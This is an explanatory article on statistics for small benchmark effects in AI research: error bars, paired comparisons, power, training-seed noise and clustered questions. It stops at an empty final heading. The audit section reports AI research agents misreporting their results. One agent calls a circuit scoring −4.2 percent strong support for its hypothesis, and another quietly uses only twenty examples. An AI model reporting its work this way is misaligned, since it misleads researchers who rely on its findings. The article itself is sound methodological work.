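# Statistical standards for small effects in interpretability and alignment papers

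## What a small effect is and why repeated runs differ

Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely largely on comparing scores. They give two models, or one model before and after a change, the same set of questions (a benchmark), count the right answers, and attribute the difference to the change. Such differences are used heavily in alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, and in interpretability research, which tries to work out what computations inside a model produce its behaviour. The difference is often a few percentage points, or a slight shift in some quantity inside the model, so researchers need statistics to decide whether it is evidence of anything.

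Running the same recipe twice generally gives different scores, and the size of that difference determines how strongly a gap between two recipes' scores supports the claim that one is better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, noticed that every claim in their own project on Greek-language reasoning relied on the usual argument that recipe B is better because it scored y and recipe A scored x. They saw that this argument assumes a second run of recipe A would score x again, which they had never checked.

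### What researchers change and what they look at

Most of the training methods in this literature start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. To save memory, researchers often freeze the model's original weights and train a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter.

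Interpretability papers study activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that people can name each feature. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and the connections between them, proposed as an explanation of the model's behaviour on one task. Researchers test such accounts by intervening on the model. Ablation disables a component, patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift behaviour in a particular way.

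Some of these tools are themselves trained, so their scores can also vary between training runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared several autoencoder variants under three training seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices). On 9 of 34 metrics, a different variant scored best under each seed.

### Fifty against fifty-two

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a small example that can be used to explain all the basic terms. Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and model B answers 52 of the same 100 correctly.

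The effect size is how large the difference is in units that matter, here 2 percentage points. In relative terms, 52 is 4 percent more than 50, so a writer who drops the word "points" can accidentally double or halve the result. A rise from 96 to 98 percent is also 2 points, but it halves the number of errors.

The standard deviation describes the spread of individual observations. Each question scores 1 or 0, and if the model is equally likely to be right or wrong, those scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate, here the average score over 100 questions, would have if the whole test were repeated many times. For a proportion p on n questions, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, the formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for right-or-wrong scores. This gives 5 percentage points for model A. Adding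 questions reduces the standard error but doesn't change the standard deviation, and halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so A's runs from about 40 to 60. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the 95 percent belongs to the long run of intervals and not to any single one. For the difference between B and A, treating the two scores as independent, the standard error is √(5² + 5²), about 7 points, and the interval runs from −12 to +16. (A question-by-question comparison usually narrows this, because models tend to stumble on the same questions.)

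The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good and every other assumption in the calculation held. Here it is about 0.78. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. The p-value is not the probability that the models are equally good, and a high one does not show that they are, because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, the same data would be unsurprising under many other hypotheses. A significant difference may also be unimportant. With two million questions, a gap of a tenth of a point would be significant by the same calculation. This is a good reason to report the effect size with its interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of experiments on how people read statistics, found that readers who see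 intervals are less likely to state flatly that an effect exists or does not.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If B is truly 2 points better, a comparison on 100 questions has a power of about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent false alarm rate it would have if the models were identical.

### Questions, answers and training runs

All of those calculations treat the choice of questions as the source of chance. Even if A and B each answered a given question the same way every time, a different hundred equally good questions would have given different scores. This is question noise (Wang calls it data noise), and only more questions reduce it. There is no question noise if people care only about those particular questions, as in Wang's example of a driving test with a published question list. But people usually read benchmarks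 as samples of a broader skill.

Answer noise arises because a language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Miller gives an example where difficulty is spread evenly from questions the model never gets right to questions it always gets right. With one answer per question, answer noise makes up two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, because the rest of the variance is question noise.

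Miller advises against removing answer noise by making the model always choose its most probable word. On a true-or-false test of the same kind, the model would then get each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as with one random answer per question, but resampling can no longer reduce any of it.

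Training noise is the variation between models trained from the same recipe with different seeds. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw, so a checkpoint (a saved, trained model) is one sample from its recipe. A new seed changes the starting values of any new weights, the order of the training examples and sometimes which examples the run uses. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) crossed a set of seeds for the starting weights with a set for the data order to see the effect of each. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) randomised one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, and found that resampling the data caused the most variance in scores, while starting weights generally caused less than half as much.

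Training noise can be much larger than answer noise. *Projected Distillation* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on minimally corrected versions of its own wrong answers. Three training runs that differed only in the seed produced models that scored 74.9, 31.1 and 68.8 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Resampling answers from one fixed checkpoint typically changed the score by about 0.6 points on the larger benchmarks. An error bar of 0.6 points would be accurate for that checkpoint, but it would be nearly useless for judging the method because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

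Training noise doesn't always follow a bell curve. Choi and colleagues trained a detector of false answers many times, changing only the random seed. Most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell short of the required level, and several of those did little better than guessing. The mean accuracy fell between the two groups, where there were hardly any runs.

An apparent trend can also come from a single seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry whose score (lower is better) appeared to improve from 0.049 to 0.035, a difference of fourteen test items, as the training set grew to 2,600 examples with training seed 42. Retraining at all four data sizes with three new seeds gave averages between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one item.

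In other cases an effect keeps its direction across seeds but changes in size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each pairing of a base model with a dataset, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. But for one small Llama model, the combination of training noise and answer noise meant that the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A gap of that size between two datasets, with one run on each, would be weak evidence for ranking them, though the evidence that fine-tuning erodes safety is much stronger.

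Sometimes the noise is small. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a new way of training a smaller model under the guidance of a larger one, and ran both it and the standard method with three training seeds. The gain of about seven points appeared in all three runs and was well above the spread between them, which one run of each method could not have shown.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, separates these sources in one model of a score. Carried over from game maps to benchmark questions, it gives the variance of a recipe's average score as

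V = T/r + Q/n + I/(rn) + A/(rnk)

for r training runs, n questions and k answers per question. T is the variance between training runs, Q the variance in difficulty between questions, and A the variance between repeated answers. I covers the fact that one run finds certain questions easier than another run does. The number of answers, k, appears only under A. The first term, T/r, contains neither n nor k, so with a single training run it stays at full size however large the benchmark and however often the model answers.

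Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. A developer choosing between two finished models can ignore training noise, because the claim is only about those two checkpoints. Training noise does matter for a claim that a method works better, because that claim is about future training runs. *Projected Distillation* makes this distinction and judges claims about its method against the spread between training seeds. The distinction matters in practice because companies often apply a published recipe to their own data instead of using the original checkpoint. Yet when Choi and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned models, they found results from more than one training run for only three of them.

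### Why low power exaggerates

A weak test misses real effects, and the results that do reach significance tend to be unreliable.

In the hundred-question example, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so only an observed gap of 14 points or more counts as significant. If B is truly 2 points better than A, any significant gap is at least seven times the true one. Because the true difference is so small relative to the noise, about one significant result in five will wrongly show A ahead.

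Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named these two failures type M (magnitude) and type S (sign) errors. Their main example was a published claim that the most attractive parents have more daughters, 56 percent against 48 percent, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on birth ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under 1 point. They calculated that even if the difference were a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time and overstate the effect about eightfold. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50 percent, and wrong signs become a problem when it falls below 10 percent. At 80 percent power, the usual target, significant results overstate the effect by only 12 percent on average.

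Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) applied this point to language research in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. They imagined a 500-question benchmark on which a new model is truly 2 percentage points better than the old one and the two models agree on 90 percent of the questions. The power is about 25 percent, and the comparisons that reach significance show an average gain of nearly 4 points. With 2,000 questions, the power rises to almost 80 percent and significant results barely exaggerate the gain.

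*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that calculating type S and type M errors helps little in designing or interpreting studies. It recommends testing against a minimum effect worth caring about, or reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed difference that could have reached significance (14 points in the example above). The disagreement is over which statistic to report, and both sides accept that selecting for significance inflates effects.

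Searching through many recipes inflates measured effects in the same way. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between the best and worst recipe in a search grows with the number of recipes tried, even when all the recipes are equally good. They also did 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics, partly to test whether it matters which of two skills a model learns first. The largest difference among six pairs of skills was 6.2 points, more than the 5.4 points they had calculated three seeds could reliably detect. When they repeated the identical protocol twice, the difference was +1.0 points the first time and −1.5 the second.

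## What papers report about uncertainty

Readers can judge a published gain of two points only if the paper also reports how much the score varies and what makes it vary. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks for this in a required checklist and rejects submissions without it before review. The 2026 checklist has sixteen questions, and the seventh is about error bars.

### What NeurIPS asks for

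Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a sentence or two of justification. To answer yes, they need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support their main claims. Under the guidelines, they should state which source of variability the error bars capture, such as the split between training and test data, the starting weights, the random draw of some parameter, or repeats of the whole run under the same conditions. They should also explain how they calculated the bars (for example, with a formula or with the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data), state any assumptions, and say whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

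With few runs, the size of an error bar depends heavily on which measure of uncertainty it shows. Suppose three training seeds score 70, 72 and 74 percent. A paper could correctly report 72 ± 2 (the standard deviation), 72 ± 1.2 (the standard error) or 72 ± 5 (a 95% confidence interval). The confidence interval is widest because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. NeurIPS accepts either the standard deviation or the standard error, as long as the paper says which one it reports.

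Which source of variability an author measures can matter even more. An author who measured only answer noise could truthfully say yes even where training noise is far larger, as it was for *Projected Distillation*.

Answering no to the NeurIPS question on error bars does little harm. NeurIPS tells authors that a no is generally not grounds for rejection, and its example of a proper justification is that error bars would take too much computation. It warns that reviewers will take a no badly on two other questions, whether the abstract's claims match the paper's contributions and whether others could reproduce the experiments, but it gives no such warning for error bars.

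When NeurIPS (2021) introduced the checklist, it borrowed ideas and some exact wording from earlier ones, including a reproducibility checklist for machine learning. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language research, tells authors that it based its own checklist largely on the 2021 version. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, quotes the 2023 question, a single sentence that gives variation between random seeds as its example, and objects to the longer requirements that followed in 2024. Recht accepts the basic question because so much of machine learning relies on randomised algorithms that it is worth checking whether a result is stable or varies wildly.

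### How many papers comply

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. To find them, they searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for keywords, screened the results with a language model and passed the remainder to 29 expert reviewers. Only 16 percent of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is approximate because reviewers sometimes coded the same paper differently. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement across all the questions, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

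Bean and colleagues also found that only 17 percent of the papers selected any of their questions at random from a defined pool. The usual standard error treats the questions as a random sample of all those that could test the skill, so an error bar based on it leaves out any bias from choosing questions for convenience.

De Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, examined over 2,000 works on language models released between 2020 and June 2024. The sample consisted of the most-cited works that cite the GPT-3 or GPT-4 papers, and a language model labelled each one against a list of criteria. Of the 57 percent of papers that claimed state-of-the-art results, only a quarter included statistical tests. Papers that made no such claim included tests more often.

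The one-quarter figure may be too high. De Wynter's instructions to the labelling model gave a Pearson correlation as an example of a statistical test, so a paper could qualify without testing its main comparison. In a hand-checked sample of 100 papers, only 89 percent of the labels for this criterion were correct, so the true share could be several points higher or lower.

Among papers claiming state-of-the-art results, the share with statistical tests fell between 2023 and 2024. Limitations sections became 40 percent more common between 2021 and 2022, around the time that the main language-research conferences made them compulsory, and then held steady. De Wynter concludes that conference checklists curb some problems, but the evidence for this is the rise in limitations sections, which authors had to include. Checklists only ask about statistical tests, which became rarer. De Wynter did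 not separate papers by venue, so neither trend isolates the effect of a conference's rules. Authors had little incentive to add tests, since De Wynter found no detectable difference in citations between papers with and without them.

### Checking interpretability projects against their own results

Those two audits covered language-model research in general. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) audited mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that compares a project's write-up with its plan, code and data and then reruns the experiments, and applied it to thirty projects. AI research agents did twenty of these, ten replicating known results and ten exploring open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories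 behind papers by human researchers, including well-known work on locating and editing facts inside a model.

One of the checks, much like the NeurIPS question, is whether the key results come with error bars, confidence intervals or tests, and a clear explanation of the variability they capture. Twenty-four of the thirty projects failed it: all twenty agent projects and four of the ten human ones. Ten repositories are too few to estimate a rate for the field precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the human projects' 40% failure rate would run from about 17% to 69%. The evidence for a difference between human and agent projects is stronger, since if the six passes were distributed at random among the thirty projects, all six would be human projects less than once in 2,000 times. Human experts who applied the same checklist mostly agreed with MechEvalAgent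 on checks of this kind, but the experts were three of the paper's own authors.

Direct contradictions between results and conclusions were much rarer. Bai and colleagues report an average failure rate of 27.3 percent across five consistency checks and give separate rates for four of them. These figures imply a rate of about 3 percent for the fifth, which checks whether the written conclusions match the recorded results.

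That project appears to be an AI agent's replication of a well-known study of how a small language model, GPT-2, picks the right name in a sentence. If John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". The agent proposed a circuit for this behaviour and measured how much of the full model's preference for the right name the circuit kept. A perfect circuit would score 100 percent, and one with no preference would score 0. This one scored −4.2 percent, so it slightly preferred the wrong name, yet the agent wrote that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised the published finding from its training data. Error bars would hardly have helped here, because noise could not plausibly explain the gap between −4.2 percent and a good score.

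The count of one in thirty depends on a narrow definition of contradiction. Seven projects failed a broader check on whether authors justified their design choices and conclusions. In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important, but disabling the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. The random components are a null model, which is a comparison in which the claimed mechanism is absent.

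Bai and colleagues could find both of these problems by reading the write-up next to the recorded output. They found a third only when MechEvalAgent reran the code. An agent studying how a model predicts acronyms had reported a correlation score of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first twenty examples, without saying so, while the rerun used the full dataset. MechEvalAgent counted the mismatch as a failure because it exceeded a fixed tolerance of 5 percent. But if the score is an ordinary correlation coefficient, its standard error on twenty examples is more than 0.1, so the choice of examples could easily produce a gap of 0.06. The agent was wrong not to disclose the small sample, but the gap is weak evidence that anything else went wrong, and a tolerance based on the standard error would have allowed for it.

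### Workshops and main conferences

Interpretability researchers also present work at workshops, short meetings attached to the main conferences, where the requirements are looser. In their call for papers, the organisers of the 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop said that reviewers would judge originality, technical strength and relevance. They invited qualitative, exploratory analysis and did not require error bars. Reviewers did not have to read appendices, so they could miss an error analysis placed there. But the organisers cared about rigour. They listed how to hold qualitative work to a high standard as a discussion topic, and they gave third prize to a paper on testing circuits as statistical hypotheses.

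Later calls for papers are similarly open. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS asked for papers of up to four or nine pages that "convincingly argue for why they further the field". The following spring, in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), it welcomed work at any stage, including papers that the main conference had already accepted. A workshop paper can therefore report either early or finished work. By contrast, BlackboxNLP (2025), a long-running workshop on interpreting language models, publishes full papers only on completed research and accepts work in progress only as extended abstracts outside its formal proceedings.

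Main conferences expect more, though their guidance for reviewers barely mentions statistics. In its general criteria for 2026, NeurIPS asks reviewers whether the claims are well supported and whether the work is complete. It contrasts this standard with workshops, where ideas may be "only partially supported or in progress". The criteria do not mention error bars, so only the checklist covers them. The submission template says reviewers will treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but NeurIPS's instructions to reviewers tell them to "feel free" to use it. Whether a missing error bar counts against a paper is therefore largely up to the reviewer.

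The two kinds of venue also treat negative results differently. The ICML workshop welcomed them if they were rigorous. NeurIPS also has a category for them, but the result must be surprising and must change how researchers understand an important question. A careful rerun showing that a modest published gain was noise might not qualify, since few readers would find it surprising. If such reruns stay unpublished while the original gains appear, the literature will exaggerate effects, as Gelman and Carlin described. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is one of several proposals for a stricter standard. It calls for interpretability researchers to develop shared guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing.

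### Reasons for leaving error bars out

NeurIPS gives cost as an example of a justification for omitting error bars. It can be a good reason not to measure training noise, since doing a large training run three times triples the cost. Estimating question noise requires no further runs, because it can be calculated from the score and the number of questions. Estimating answer noise requires more answers from the same model, which is usually far cheaper than training another one. Cost can therefore justify leaving out error bars across training seeds, but not reporting no error bars at all.

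Readers can partly check a claim that repeated runs would have taken too much compute, because the next question on the NeurIPS checklist is about computing resources. Papers should state the compute used for each run and whether the project needed more than the reported experiments, for example for failed or preliminary runs. A team that tried twenty recipes once each could have tried fewer and repeated its main comparison. If a team has enough compute for only one run, it can still limit its claim to the checkpoint it trained.

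An author who relies on the size of an effect instead of reporting error bars still needs at least a rough estimate of the noise, perhaps from a smaller model or from earlier work with the same recipe. Even a gain of 20 points may be within the noise, since the three training runs of *Projected Distillation* differed by twice as much. Bai and colleagues' audit gives some support to relying on effect size. Only two of the thirty projects failed a check that the reported effects were clearly non-trivial compared with the baseline or the variability, so at least 22 passed this check without an adequate measure of uncertainty. But without such a measure, nobody can really compare an effect with the variability.

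Exploratory work has a better reason to skip significance tests. A p-value is valid only if the researcher chose the comparison without looking at the data, and someone who has spent weeks browsing a model's activations for interesting patterns hasn't done that. Reporting p = 0.01 for the most striking pattern would make it look more secure than it is. But exploratory researchers can report how many examples they looked at, how they picked the ones they show and how much the measurement varies between them. They can also say that they were exploring, and hold off on the general claim until someone has tested the pattern on new data.

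## How small a difference a benchmark can detect

The simplest comparison is between two finished models that answer the same questions, with no claim about their training methods. Even here, the smallest gap that counts as evidence is often larger than the gains papers report. This minimum gap depends on the number of questions, the models' accuracy and, to a surprising degree, the researcher's choice of analysis. Three widely used benchmarks serve as examples below. HumanEval has 164 Python programming problems, MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues to fix, taken from 12 Python projects.

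### Question variance and answer variance

Suppose a model has probability u of answering a given question correctly. Its score on that question is 1 or 0, with variance u(1 − u). The answer variance is the average of u(1 − u) over all the questions, and the question variance is the variance of u across questions. They add up to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average accuracy, so the standard error of the mean score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), regardless of how much each variance contributes.

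The best way to reduce noise depends on how much of it comes from differences between questions and how much from models answering the same question inconsistently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent when a table question was repeated than when a logic question was, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating each question would therefore help more with the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

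### Comparing question by question

The variance of the difference between models A and B on a randomly chosen question is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

and the standard error of the gap between their average scores is √(Var(A − B)/n). An unpaired analysis treats the two sets of scores as unrelated and leaves out the covariance. But models tend to fail the same questions, so the covariance is usually positive and leaving it out overstates the noise. Wang compares this to exams. If one student scores 50 percent this year and another scored 60 percent last year, last year's paper may have been easier. If both took the same paper, that explanation is gone.

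Pairing removes only question noise. It doesn't remove sampling noise, because the random draws behind A's answer and B's answer are independent and don't cancel. Averaging several answers per question reduces sampling noise but not question noise. Wang calculated the effect of each method on HumanEval for two models that each solve about half the problems.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
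|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In the first row, each model's score has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √2 times that, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 11 points, or about 18 problems. The last row assumes enough answers per problem to reduce the answer noise to about the level of the remaining question noise.

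Pairing requires no extra evaluation runs, but it does require each model's result on each question, which readers of a published table rarely have. For instance, the report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives unpaired confidence intervals of around ±7 points on HumanEval. With only those intervals, a reader needs a gap of about 10 points to conclude that two models differ, and Wang notes that many of the report's comparisons have smaller gaps.

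Pairing and averaging both give 8 points because they have equal effects under Wang's theoretical model. The model assumes that A and B have the same chance of success on any given question, and that these chances follow a U-shaped distribution (a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p), with many questions close to always right or always wrong. Under those assumptions, question variance and answer variance are equal, at p(1 − p)/2 each. An unpaired comparison includes both kinds for both models, 2p(1 − p) in total. Pairing removes the question variance and averaging removes the answer variance, so either one alone leaves p(1 − p). Doing both would leave no variance if Wang's model were exact. In practice some noise remains, because real models differ a little in which questions are hard for them and only a finite number of answers can be averaged.

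### What 500 questions can resolve

The model implies that Var(A − B) is about p(1 − p) for paired comparisons with one answer per question. Wang compared this rule of thumb with the measured noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that it fits most benchmarks well. One exception is multiple-choice tests on which the models do little better than guessing, where the noise is higher than the rule predicts.

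For right-or-wrong scores, the paired variance is almost exactly the share of questions that only one of the two models gets right. The rule therefore implies that this share is about a quarter for two models near 50 percent accuracy. It would be half if their successes were unrelated.

If only one of two models is right on a quarter of the questions in a 500-question benchmark, they disagree on 125 questions. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √125, or about 11 questions (2.2 points). A lead must therefore be about 22 questions, or 4.4 points, to be significant at the 5% level. For an observed lead of 2 points to be significant, the benchmark would need 1.96² × 0.25/0.02², or about 2,400 questions.

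On a benchmark of 500 questions at 50 percent accuracy, an observed gain must be at least 4.4 points, or 1.96 standard errors, to be statistically significant. If the true gain is exactly 4.4 points, the observed gain will fall short of that about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result (80 percent power), the true gain must be 2.8 standard errors, or 6.3 points. This is the minimum detectable difference. Detecting a true gain of 2 points with the same power takes about 4,900 questions. With 500, a true 2-point gain has about a 15 percent chance of reaching significance.

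The same rule gives smaller thresholds for more accurate models, though these models also have less room to improve.

| Questions | Accuracy | Smallest significant gap | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 50% | 7.7 points | 10.9 points |
| 164 | 90% | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 500 | 50% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 500 | 90% | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |

Averaging several answers to each problem can lower these figures considerably. Wang drew about 1,000 answers to each MATH500 problem and found that, for the difference between two models, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from answer noise. At 50 percent accuracy, four answers per problem would then cut the smallest significant gap from 4.4 points to 2.8 or less, and unlimited answers would cut it to about 2 or less.

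The benefit is greatest when the models are very similar. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified example, two training runs start from the same checkpoint. A graph of their scores shows run B above run A throughout, but every point uses the same 500 tasks, so the graph gives no information about question noise. In an unpaired analysis, run A came out ahead on many random resamples of the tasks. A paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors (z = 1.7), just short of significance. When Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, z rose to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005).

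That increase is about what the variance formula predicts. Question noise contributed about a sixth as much to the standard error as answer noise did, so averaging five results should cut the standard error by a factor of 2.1 and raise z to about 3.6. The five checkpoints are slightly different models, so the averaged result describes a stretch of each training run rather than a single model.

Wang also describes cases where a significant difference in average accuracy is misleading. Suppose model A has a 60 percent chance of answering each question on a true-or-false test correctly, and model B has a 61 percent chance. With enough answers, the difference becomes significant, but both models would get everything right if each answered many times and submitted its most common answer. In another case, B always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while A solves every question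 one time in ten. B averages 50 percent and A averages 10 percent. But if a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, A will eventually solve every question through repeated attempts, while B will still solve only half.

### Questions that come in groups

Many of these calculations follow Miller (2024), who advises researchers to report a standard error with every score, test differences question by question, and calculate beforehand whether the benchmark is large enough. When the answer is a single word or letter, researchers can eliminate answer noise by scoring the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of averaging repeated answers.

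In an invented example from Miller's paper, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 points on a multilingual mathematics test, but loses by 2.5 points on a set of 5,000 mathematics problems. Galleon's win is the smallest of the three differences, but it is on the largest benchmark and is the only one that is significant. The paired 95% intervals for Dreadnought's two wins both include zero.

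For planning, Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ with 80 percent power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the question variance of the difference, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' answer variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. In a worked example with no answer noise, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and therefore advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. Miller sets ω² to 1/9, but the paired formula gives 1/12 for the example's assumed correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, which reduces the requirement to about 730 questions. The advice is still sensible because most benchmarks have some answer noise, which increases the number of questions needed.

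Miller's remaining recommendation is about related questions. The usual standard error treats every question as a separate draw, but a reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong. The clustered standard error allows for this:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. The scores on those questions are s_i and s_j, and s̄ is the overall average. When a model does better than average on some passages and worse on others, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If scores within a group are always identical, each group counts as a single question. For a paired comparison, the researcher applies the same formula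 to the differences in scores.

Miller tried this on results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On a test of 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed.

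The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also grouped, because they come from only 12 projects. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public submissions and found that differences between projects typically accounted for about 3 percent of the variance in results. The effect of this small share on the standard error grows with the number of tasks per project. For a claim about Python projects in general, the standard error of one model's score would be about 1.5 times the usual figure if the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the projects. Pairing may cancel part of this increase. Wang's thresholds do not account for clustering, so they could be too low for such general claims.

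Qiu sampled problems from a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 variants from each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the correct score only about half the time.

Correcting for grouped questions using the same small sample does not fully solve the problem. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, a method closely related to the clustered standard error. With 10 templates, its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time. With 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single project, they never did, because one group contains no information about differences between groups. Qiu instead uses earlier results to estimate how similar the questions in a group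 are, then widens the ordinary interval to match. This brought coverage close to 95% for average accuracy, but it worked less well for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

### Benchmarks with few questions

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. Under the central limit theorem, averages approach this distribution as the number of questions grows, but the theorem does not specify how many are enough. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a few hundred may be too few. They simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, drawing 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generating 200 sets of results for each combination of accuracy and size. Because they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often each kind of interval contained it.

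With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable for smaller benchmarks and for comparisons of two models. Clustered standard errors did not fix this for small sets of grouped questions, and neither did the bootstrap.

The normal formula fails most clearly when accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 percent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy compatible with the result, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely and updates on the answers. Both put the lower limit for 20 out of 20 at about 84 percent. Both are easy to calculate, and for a single model's score their coverage was close to correct even in small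 samples.

In paired comparisons, the number of disagreements can matter more than the number of questions. Suppose two strong models disagree on only 12 questions, and one model answers 9 of them correctly while the other answers 3. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.08. An exact binomial test, which treats the disagreements as 12 fair coin tosses, gives 0.15.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work well for thousands of questions, and they deliberately don't set a fixed cut-off. Wang considers the approximation good enough above about 100 questions. For overall scores on HumanEval or MATH500, the approximation error is probably small compared with the effect of pairing or of ignoring clusters, unless the models score close to 0 or 100 percent. The objection to normal intervals applies more strongly to subsets. FrontierMath, a research-level mathematics benchmark,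 has around 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than 3.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran new simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and likewise warns against bootstrap intervals. But Arawjo also reports that one alternative, an existing Bayesian method for small paired comparisons, deteriorates beyond about 125 items, so it may not work on a benchmark the size of HumanEval.

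### Agent tasks and partial pooling

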